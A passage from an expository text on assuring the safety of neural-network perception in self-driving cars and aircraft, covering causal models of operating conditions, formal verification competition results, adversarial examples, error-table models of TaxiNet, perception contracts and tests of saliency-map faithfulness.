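In the theory of causation that Judea Pearl developed, hosing the track is an intervention, written do(friction = low). Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, apply this theory to driving. An intervention on a variable removes the arrows that point into it. The testers now determine the friction, so the arrow from rain to friction goes. The arrow from rain to missed detections stays, and since it isn't raining, the network misses pedestrians at its dry-weather rate. With the probabilities above, the testers would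 see very different results depending on how the road became slippery:

| Slippery road | Expected misses in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Hosed on a dry day | 1 |
| Hosed on days chosen at random | 2.9 |
| Found slippery in ordinary driving | 17 |
| Slippery in the rain | 20 |

The dry-day trials may give a fair idea of braking distances in the rain, but their miss rate is only a twentieth of the true rate for rain. When roads are slippery in ordinary driving, the miss rate is close to the true rate for rain because about 85% of these cases occur on rainy days.

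The trials can also expose a mistake in the diagram. Wet asphalt reflects light, which might confuse the network even when no rain is falling. If it did, the hosed track would produce clearly more than one miss in a thousand, and the developers would know to add an arrow from the wet road to missed detections. A sprinkler above the track would also put water on the windscreen, but it wouldn't lead people to open umbrellas.

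### When a correlation points the wrong way

Gansch and colleagues give an example in which weather affects both how bright objects look and how well a camera-based detector finds them. In their illustrative data, the detector misses fewer objects when they are bright, but it misses more if brightness increases while the mix of weather stays the same. An engineer who trusts the correlation might have the software brighten every picture, which raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the pictures towards medium brightness, as the causal analysis suggests, lowers it to 5.39%. The example shows that a measure can make the car worse even when the statistics behind it are correct. Because the differences are small and the data are invented, it can't show how often real engineers would make this mistake.

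They also compare their approach with a fault tree, a standard diagram that traces a failure back to basic events and combines them with AND and OR. The usual calculation assumes that the basic events are independent. Their example, again with invented data, has two sensors and four conditions that can degrade them: small objects, occlusion (something hides part of the object), dense traffic and distance. The fault tree treats occlusion and dense traffic as independent, while the Bayesian network links them with an arrow, because objects are more likely to be hidden in dense traffic.

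The two diagrams lead to different priorities. Engineers often rank basic events by how much the overall failure probability changes when the probability of one event changes slightly. By this measure, occlusion ranks third of the four events in the fault tree but first in the network. Engineers can also calculate how much the failure rate would fall if a condition never occurred. Removing dense traffic eliminates missed objects in the tree, but it cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6 in the network, which also allows for failures that the tree's strict ANDs and ORs rule out.

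Occlusion's first place may mislead, though, because Gansch and colleagues attribute its higher score to the confounding effect of dense traffic. An occluded object tends to be in heavy traffic, which is hard on the second sensor anyway. They therefore prefer to compare interventions:

relative causal effect = P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) / P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*ᵣ))

Here *Y* is a missed object, *x* is a condition such as heavy occlusion, and *x*ᵣ is the normal state, such as no occlusion. For missed pedestrians in the rain example, the ratio is 20 for rain and 1 for low friction. Misses are about eight and a half times as common on slippery roads as on others, but low friction does not cause them, so better tyres would not prevent any.

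The method depends on drawing the arrows correctly. Gansch and colleagues propose that experts draw them and that the probabilities come from data, because correlations don't show which variable is the cause and experts' estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. The safety argument then rests on the assumption that the experts' diagram is correct. Developers may be able to share some of the work of drawing these diagrams. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, 2022) analyses the causes of general classes of danger for a whole class of systems, whereas most such analyses cover the hazards of one particular system. If several manufacturers used the same diagram, more people would have reason to check it.

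### From probabilities to equations

A structural causal model replaces the tables with equations, each of which calculates a variable from its causes and a random term. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) builds on this idea with models that combine cause-and-effect relations with probabilities and logical constraints, and that cover the system's internal state as well as its surroundings. These models are meant to describe the circumstances in which the system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and a machine can check.

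For the braking car, such a model could include the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *μg* · (√(*t*² + 2*d*/(*μg*)) − *t*)

where *μ* is the friction, *t* the delay before braking and *d* the distance at which the network reports the pedestrian. The constraint is that the car's speed never exceeds *v*ₘₐₓ. With a half-second delay, a friction of 0.3 and a report at 25 metres, the limit is 39 km/h. If the rain also delays the report until 15 metres, it drops to 29 km/h. A safety requirement that only allowed for the slippery road would set the limit 10 km/h too high. The equation for *v*ₘₐₓ is ordinary physics, and the causal model adds that rain changes both *μ* and *d*.

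An investigator can also use the equations to work out whether a particular accident would have happened under different conditions. Suppose the car was doing 50 km/h on a road with a friction of 0.3, received its report at 25 metres and hit someone. Would it have stopped if it had been doing 38 km/h? The investigator can answer this counterfactual question by changing the speed in the equation and keeping everything else about the accident fixed, which shows that the car would have stopped just in time. Statistics on similar accidents would only give the share of cars that stop from 38 km/h.

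Zou and colleagues use driving examples to show how engineers can analyse hazards and derive requirements with such a model. They also propose verifying probabilistic guarantees with the model and basing run-time monitors on it. The examples show that engineers can apply the method, but testing whether it helps them find hazards that a fault tree would miss would require giving both methods to comparable teams.

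In AI research, a "world model" usually means a representation that an AI system learns and uses to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why such models aren't enough for a safety argument. A learned model may pick up that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety argument depends on how worsening visibility changes the risk. The learned model also often leaves out the assumptions behind the argument. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI use the term differently, to mean a description of the world against which to prove that a system is safe.

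### Operating conditions from recorded data

Everything so far starts with people writing down what they think matters. Christensen and colleagues start from records instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, with a label for whether it belongs to the ODD. Around each point *xᵢ* that does belong, their method places a bell-shaped function *αᵢ* that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where the records lie close together. A new condition *x* then gets the score

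*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*))

which is close to 1 if *x* lies very near one recorded point or fairly near several. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold with records they have held back, so that at most a chosen share of valid conditions, say 10%, will fall outside, provided future conditions resemble the recorded ones. If a point with the label "outside" scores too high, the method narrows the bells that contribute most until it no longer does.

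The main test used data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 records) and one for horizontal ones (385,925). The true limits of both ODDs were known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the result against a million test points for each. With the threshold set for 10%, over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% and 74% of all the test points. But the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the points that were inside, because the records did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

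They also tried it on a region they deliberately excluded from the vertical system's ODD. A simpler approach, which draws the smallest convex shape around the data, wrongly admitted 55% of test points from that region. Their method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they gave it examples from the region, labelled "outside".

So most of the method's errors are cautious ones, at least when the records come from the same source as the test points. Christensen and colleagues didn't test it on data with wrong labels or on conditions that change between development and use. They also warn that the score reflects how dense the data are, not how safe the conditions are. If a fleet drove through rain for a year and often failed to detect pedestrians, the method would place rain well inside the ODD unless someone labelled those records as outside.

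A record also contains only what somebody decided to measure. If no coordinate describes what pedestrians are carrying, the street has the same coordinates and gets the same high score whether or not the man has his carton. More driving would add data points but not that coordinate. The method can treat a combination of speed and friction as unfamiliar if it never occurred in the data, but it can't detect an unfamiliar feature that nobody recorded.

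### Can a context model be small enough, or complete?

The diagram helps keep a causal model of a city street to a manageable size. Twenty variables with four values each have over a trillion combinations, but if no variable has more than three arrows pointing into it, the tables need at most 20 × 4³ × 3 = 3,840 probabilities. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) goes further by dividing such models into self-contained modules and representing events over time in a constant amount of space. This solves the storage problem, but experts still have to defend every arrow, and some rows of the tables will describe combinations so rare that nobody has data on them.

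Another way to keep a model small is to include only variables that matter for safety. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, suggest a test for models that a vehicle uses to choose its actions. A possible future matters if including it changes which actions are acceptable, how they rank, or how much evidence an action requires. By the same test, a context model for the braking car could leave out the colour of shopfronts if it never affects whether the car brakes in time. But the network might be sensitive to that colour. The network that told two kinds of animal apart used background snow, which would have looked irrelevant to anyone building a context model for it.

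The harder objection is that nobody can prove such a model complete. As Ma and colleagues put it, better calibration cannot recover a hazard that lies outside the possibilities a model represents. The data may not reveal the hazard either. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 carries a large carton and the network misses nine out of ten of them. The dry-weather miss rate then rises from 10 to about 10.9 in 10,000. Developers who saw that figure would most likely adjust the rate in their table, and the model would fit the data again while still omitting cartons.

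A language model could help fill such gaps by proposing thousands of things that might hide a pedestrian, far more cheaply than a workshop of experts can. Ma and colleagues see a similar role for it while the vehicle is driving, where it might suggest that someone is standing behind a parked van, but they require observations or calibrated predictions to establish how probable that is. Using language models for suggestions and other evidence for probabilities seems sensible for context models too. Even a long list of suggestions is not guaranteed to be complete, however, and a model that learned about streets from people's writing and photographs may well overlook some of the same things people do.

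Developers can also revise the model once cars are on the road. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the scenarios against data from systems in operation, to make sure the list contains everything those systems have encountered. Only this method can reveal a hazard that neither people nor AI thought of. But by then a car has met the hazard, and someone still has to recognise it. If the network fails to detect the man with the carton and he steps back onto the kerb in time, the car's list of detected pedestrians will not include him.

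A causal model is still more useful than the one-line ODD, which also omits the carton. If the model includes parked vans and umbrellas as things that hide pedestrians, it at least prompts a reviewer to ask what else could hide them.

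## What can be proved about a neural network, and about what

The network premise in the braking car's argument is that whenever *A* holds, the network reports every pedestrian from at least 25 metres away. This covers every picture that meets the assumptions, but tests check only one picture at a time. A trained neural network is a very long formula, and there are mathematical methods for proving things about a formula for infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output should have, and uses such methods to try to prove that the property holds throughout the region.

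### Bounds, cases and counterexamples

Take a toy network whose inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, *p* and *q*, each between 0 and 1. It has two units in the middle, each of which replaces negative values with zero, and it adds their outputs:

*y* = max(0, *p* − *q*) + max(0, *q* − *p*)

Suppose the developers want a proof that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The verifier starts by computing bounds layer by layer. The difference *p* − *q* lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they allow both units to be positive at once, which can't happen.

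So the verifier splits the region. If *p* ≥ *q*, the second unit outputs 0, and if *p* < *q*, the first unit outputs 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1, and the two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. If the developers had asked for *y* ≤ 0.8, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as *p* = 1, *q* = 0, which anyone could check by running the network.

Real networks need far more splitting. Every unit that could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these cases one by one by computing tighter bounds, which let them rule out huge groups at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine bounds and splitting on graphics processors.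 Another entrant, NeuralSAT, adapts the search methods of general-purpose logic solvers. A tool that runs out of time has neither proved nor disproved the property it was checking.

### Five numbers about two aircraft

The classic test for verifiers is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

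Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify the region of inputs they care about. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" in every encounter where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Researchers posed ten such properties in 2017. Some of the queries took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds per query, and three of them settled all 186 queries, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

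A counterexample here is a specific encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can judge whether it could happen and how bad the advice would be. The proofs cover only the advice, but whether aircraft that follow it stay apart also depends on how they move.

### From five numbers to 150,000

A neural network that processes camera images takes pixels as input, and nobody can write down a formula for the set of all pictures with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

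Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower. They take a picture *x* that a person has labelled, allow every pixel value to change by at most *ε*, and ask whether the network's answer can change:

for all *x*′: if |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *j*, then *x*′ gets the same label as *x*

This property is called local robustness. If *ε* is one brightness level, each value from a one-megapixel colour camera can stay the same or go up or down by one level, so the region contains up to 3^3,000,000 pictures, a number with 1.4 million digits. To a person, they all look like the same photograph. When the man on the kerb picks up his carton, thousands of pixels change by much more than one level, and the new picture is outside the region.

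The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, did on the aircraft networks and on several sets of image queries.

| Task | Weights in each network | Input values | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
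| Large photographs (VGG16 network) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size is less of an obstacle than it once was. The tool proved all 18 queries about a network with 138 million weights. Those queries ranged from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. It left 77 queries unresolved for transformers about two thousand times smaller, because their arithmetic is harder to bound. The percentages don't measure how often a typical picture is provable, because the people who set the queries often removed the easy ones first.

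The field is moving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists seven competing tools, and thirteen competed in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that one new technique had more than halved the running time on some control problems.

The competition's closest match to the car's pedestrian detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. The property to be proved is that at least one of the network's boxes still detects the same object with enough confidence, however the pixels change within the limit. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 queries. But the images are 52 pixels square, and a one-megapixel camera has about 370 times as many pixels.

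Another set of queries replaces arbitrary pixel changes with tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along the camera's axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The networks recognise objects in a room, and the winner proved 93 of 100 queries. Queries about camera movements seem much more useful for a car than ones about arbitrary pixel changes, but at 50 km/h the braking car moves 46 centimetres between frames, about 46,000 times that hundredth of a millimetre.

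### Adversarial examples

When a verifier refutes local robustness, it finds an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such inputs in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) and found that the same alteration could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures, so the effect isn't specific to one training run.

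Finding one usually doesn't take a verifier. Training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss *L*. An attacker leaves the weights alone and nudges the picture in the direction that increases it:

*x* ← *x* + *η* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

After each step, the attacker moves any pixel that has strayed too far back within *ε* of its original value.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose a unit adds up 150,528 pixel values with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If every pixel changes by one brightness level (1/255) in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If each pixel goes up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. The aimed change has nearly 400 times the effect, so a tester who adds random noise could easily miss the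 problem.

A network's accuracy on test pictures can fail to carry over even to pictures that look almost identical. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, but a verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under pixel changes of up to 2/255 for only 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. That leaves at least 10.9% of the test pictures for which the network was right about the picture and wrong about a nearly identical one.

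The developers had already trained this network specifically to make such proofs possible. When they trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 57.2%. A pedestrian detector with a similar loss of accuracy would be too inaccurate to use.

Adversarial examples matter to a car's safety argument even if nobody is attacking the car. They show that a network can find a pedestrian in one picture and miss her in a very similar one, so an assessor can't safely assume, as they could for a person, that success on one picture means success on the other. How often the network will fail on the street has to be estimated statistically. Adversarial examples don't show this, because the network may be wrong on almost none of the pictures near a given one, and changes in sunlight and rain aren't chosen to cause errors.

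### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. The organisers of the competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. A wrong claim of proof comes to light only if someone else finds a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even so, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

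One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The organisers penalised it for ten answers on other queries. The people who set the transformer queries had removed most of those with known adversarial examples, so few of the remaining queries could expose a false proof. They warn that their queries may not reveal unsound verifiers. An assessor who received the 200 proofs as evidence for a safety case would have no way to tell which explanation was right.

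The obvious remedy is for tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so people can inspect it thoroughly.

Another problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query had both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points, probably because a rule for borderline cases accepts a counterexample if the network's output is within 0.0001 of violating the property. For a car, the remedy is to require a margin larger than any rounding error, but then even a proof about the network alone relies on a model of the computer that runs it.

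### Proofs over pictures that a network has drawn

One way to get a formula for "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" is to use another network to generate images of it. In one set of queries, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate is always close to the input distance.

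The region now has a physical meaning, as it did for the aircraft. The winner proved 8 of 21 such queries and refuted 12. A refutation could mean either that the second network misjudged the distance or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place. A related set joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59.

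These proofs apply to any picture the generator can produce from inputs in the region. The generator now serves as the context model, and it is a trained network that nobody can interpret. If its training pictures contained no low sun, it probably can't produce pictures with one, in which case the proof doesn't cover low sun.

### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Engineers can also leave the network out of the proof. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The safety requirements say that the aircraft must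 never stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

They divided the positions and angles into a few ranges and ran the network on 11,108 pictures for which the true values were known. Counting the answers gave a table of how often the network mistakes one range for another. For the angle, with the ranges numbered 0 to 2, it comes out as follows:

| True range | Network estimates 0 | Network estimates 1 | Network estimates 2 |
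|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (7,035 pictures) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 (2,101 pictures) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 (1,972 pictures) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table replaces both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true range, the controller uses that estimate to choose an action, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next true state. The result is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever breaks one of the limits.

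This simplifies the problem a great deal. A picture contains 216,000 numbers, while the table for the angle has nine entries, however many weights the network has. The engineers can also build the table without seeing the weights. And the answer is about what matters, whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway, rather than the labels of individual pictures.

The proof's information about the network comes only from counting its outputs on a set of test pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that these pictures are independent samples of what the aircraft will see, and that the mix of pictures doesn't change over time. TaxiNet estimates heading far less accurately in dark images than in bright ones, so the calculation applies only if the aircraft meets the same mix of light and dark as the test set. An aircraft that taxis only at dusk would need a different table of counts.

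The error rates estimated from these counts are also uncertain. The network never mistook range 1 for range 2 in 2,101 pictures, so the model treats that mistake as impossible. But a network with a true error rate of 0.14% would still make no such mistakes in about one in twenty samples of that size. Păsăreanu and colleagues account for this uncertainty by passing the raw counts to a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the final safety probability. The interval reflects the limited number of pictures, but not the possibility that they are unrepresentative.

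Less obviously, the model also assumes that the network's errors are independent from one picture to the next. Suppose, to simplify, that an aircraft pointing in range 2 leaves the taxiway unless the network recognises this at least once in five pictures. The network gets range 2 wrong 48.4% of the time, so the model gives a probability of 0.484⁵, or 2.7%, that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. But if the errors come from glare that lasts for all five pictures, the probability could be as high as 48%. The same problem arises when the car's network misses the pedestrian in every frame. An engineer could add glare to the model as a state that persists, but only after identifying it as a possible cause of errors.

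The same study adds a check that accepts or rejects each picture before the controller uses the estimate. The check accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 pictures. When it rejects one, the system takes another, and after too many rejections in a row the system stops. The engineers rebuild the error table from the accepted pictures only. Again, the model gives every new picture the same 17.9% chance of rejection, whether or not the previous one was rejected.

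The error table can also be used in the approach that starts from a condition on the network's outputs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues put TaxiNet's error probabilities into a PRISM model with a monitor that follows the estimates. They could not prove that the camera and network meet the condition, but they could calculate the probability that it holds.

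### Perception contracts

Engineers can describe the perception network's error with a limit instead of probabilities. In a perception contract, the network's estimate stays within some distance *r* of the truth whenever the stated assumptions hold. The limit can vary with the situation, and may be larger for distant objects, for example. The engineers then prove that the rest of the system is safe for every error within the limit.

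The braking car needs 21 metres to stop. Suppose the network's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian can be off by up to 3 metres either way, and the program brakes when the estimate falls to a threshold *T*. In the worst case the pedestrian is really at *T* − 3, so the car is safe if *T* − 3 ≥ 21, or *T* ≥ 24 metres. This proof holds even if the network is wrong by 3 metres in every frame, so it needs no assumptions about how often errors occur or whether they cluster.

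No verifier can establish the 3 metres for real streets, so the figure has to come from measurements. One method, conformal prediction, sorts the errors on pictures that the developers held back. With 999 such pictures, the error on the next picture has a probability of at least 95% of being no larger than the 950th smallest error, as long as that picture comes from the same source as the others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points to such limits, adjusted to the state of the system, as a way to connect learned perception to formal reasoning.

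Up to one picture in twenty can still fall outside the contract, and the proof doesn't cover those pictures. A 95% guarantee for each picture therefore doesn't give a 95% guarantee for a whole journey. Păsăreanu and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that replaced the network with a limit on its error, and it is one reason they use probabilities throughout.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues generalise this way of working in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The TaxiNet study is a small example, with the Markov chain as its world model, the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees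 as its specification, and PRISM as its verifier. The proposal also covers AI systems far more capable than a taxiing controller. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop the approach.

The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. In the competition, for example, the winner settled all 80 queries about whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable, 68 of them with proofs. But the "drone" in these queries is itself a small network, trained to imitate the equations of a drone's flight in two dimensions. The proofs are correct for that network, and experiments would have to show whether it is close enough to a real drone for the proofs to hold in flight.

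One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. The braking car's engineers needn't know the friction of a street if they prove safety for every value above 0.55. This works well for quantities that somebody has listed, but a more cautious model puts tighter limits on what the system can do. A model that allowed any friction down to 0.1 would cover ice too, but the car would then have to stay below about 23 km/h all year. Caution about friction also doesn't help with a carton that isn't in the model.

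Supporters can also choose applications where people already have good models. An electricity grid obeys known equations. For instance, the power arriving at each junction must equal the power leaving it. The competition includes networks that predict how to run a grid, with queries about how badly their predictions could violate such constraints. Of the 69 queries, the winner proved 62 and refuted 6. Because physics supplies the specification and nobody has to define a pedestrian, a grid seems to meet the proposal's demands far better than a city street does.

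Another objection used to be the work involved, because people had to write the models and the proofs by hand, but that is changing. An AI coding assistant wrote almost all of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. Its two developers built it in about two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the organisers found no incorrect answers from it in the main part of the competition. AI may soon make proofs easy to produce, and if a separate program checks each proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. However, no comparable program can check whether a world model matches a real street.

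### Combining learned and model-based parts

Sifakis and Harel argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) that a self-driving car can't be built with conventional model-based design alone, or with only a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. The first can't cope with the complexity of the surroundings, and the second can't be trusted enough. They favour hybrid designs that use model-based parts wherever someone can write the rules and learned parts elsewhere. They don't expect this to make the whole system provable, and they consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to assess it as a whole.

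The braking car is already a hybrid, so its safety argument includes a premise about braking that engineers can prove. If one network controlled the brakes directly from the pictures, there would be no list of pedestrians to which engineers could attach an error table or a contract. The drawback of the division is that the braking program receives only what the network passes on. If the list has room only for pedestrians, the man with the carton is missing from it, and the car does not brake for him even though the braking program has been fully verified.

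Choosing what information the parts pass to each other is therefore a safety decision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component also report how uncertain it is and under what conditions its answer should hold, and that it be able to answer "unknown". If it reported an unidentified object in the lane, the braking program could at least slow the vehicle. But this helps only if the network reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and a network can be wrong about a man behind a box while reporting high confidence.

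## Experiments on explanations: can they supply the missing model of the component?

If an engineer could establish that the braking car's network recognises people mainly by their heads and shoulders, she could predict, before any car encountered him, that it would miss the man whose carton hides both. Nobody has such an account of the network, but explanation methods might provide one and so fill this gap in the system model.

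To be useful in a safety argument, the account must be faithful, meaning that the network really does use heads and shoulders to produce its answers, even if another explanation looks plausible. It must hold over a region of inputs, such as all adults in daylight, because the argument covers pedestrians the car hasn't encountered yet. It must also predict the network's failures, which is harder than describing its successes.

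Most methods explain a single output, for instance by marking the pixels in a picture that most affected it. Others describe the whole network by searching its internal signals for familiar concepts or for the steps of a calculation. Some researchers would avoid the problem by using a network that people can understand directly.

### Heat maps and attribution scores

The simplest heat map shows, for every pixel, how much the network's pedestrian score *f* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, which an attacker also follows to construct an adversarial example. It describes tiny changes well, but a carton changes thousands of pixels by a lot. Guided backpropagation calculates the same derivative but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of signals in one of the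 network's last layers and marks the cells whose signals raise the score.

Attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide up the score instead. They compare the picture with a baseline, which may be an all-black picture or a sample of training pictures, and give each input *j* a share *φ*ⱼ so that

Σⱼ *φ*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*₀

where *f*₀ is the average score on the baseline. If the pedestrian scores 0.9 and the baseline 0.1, the shares add up to 0.8. It is tempting to conclude that raising an input with a positive share would raise the score, but this doesn't follow.

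Two toy networks each have a single input, the brightness *b* of a pedestrian's coat. Network A's score is *b*. Network B's score rises to 1 at *b* = 0.25, then falls linearly to 0.5 at *b* = 0.5. For a coat of brightness 0.5 and a black baseline, both methods give brightness a share of 0.5 in both networks, because the networks have the same score at the baseline and the same score for the actual coat. But if the sun brightens the coat to 0.6, A's score rises to 0.6 and B's drops to 0.3.

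Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a network could contain any such zigzag, using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer whether raising an input raises the score is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem is about the worst case, and real networks may zigzag less, although the methods also failed in experiments on eight standard datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone with a definite question can often do better by running the network many times on altered inputs. For the coat, that means brightening it and recording the score. This approach only tests alterations that somebody thinks of trying.

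### Explaining a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that has become standard. They replaced the weights of photograph-classifying networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A faithful heat map should degrade as the learned weights are replaced.

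Randomising the network changed the plain derivative maps and the Grad-CAM maps. It barely changed guided backpropagation, which gave almost the same explanation for a randomised network as for a working one. Integrated Gradients was in between. Randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, and a person could easily have accepted the map. Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp boundaries without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

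The test has held up better than the conclusions drawn from it about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested detectors that find people, among other objects, which is closer to the case of the braking car. They judged the maps by eye for 15 detections and concluded that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of explanation method. One detector, Faster R-CNN, produced a checkerboard pattern once its weights were random. They count this as a failure in the captions but say in the text that every method passed, so an assessor should probably not rely much on this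 test.

### Covering up the important pixels

Passing the random-weights test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A more demanding test masks the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score drops, or keeps only those pixels and checks whether the score stays high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these among several measures of faithfulness that aren't equivalent. Another measure checks only that the shares add up to the right total, and SHAP satisfies it by construction.

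Covering a head with a grey square makes a picture unlike any of the training pictures, so the score may drop because the head mattered or because the picture is now strange. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the covered patches, what fills them, and whether the tester tracks the score for the network's answer or for the correct one. It also cites a benchmark that avoided testing the network on unfamiliar pictures by retraining it after removing the highlighted pixels. On that benchmark, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

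### The watermark experiment

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting a defect, so that they know what a faithful explanation should reveal. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) did this with photographs of cats and dogs. One group of networks trained on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. A second group trained with the watermark on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures, and a third trained on pictures without it.

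The first group learned the shortcut. These networks scored a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79% of the time when the watermark appeared equally often on both animals. For the second group, the figure was about 89% in both cases.

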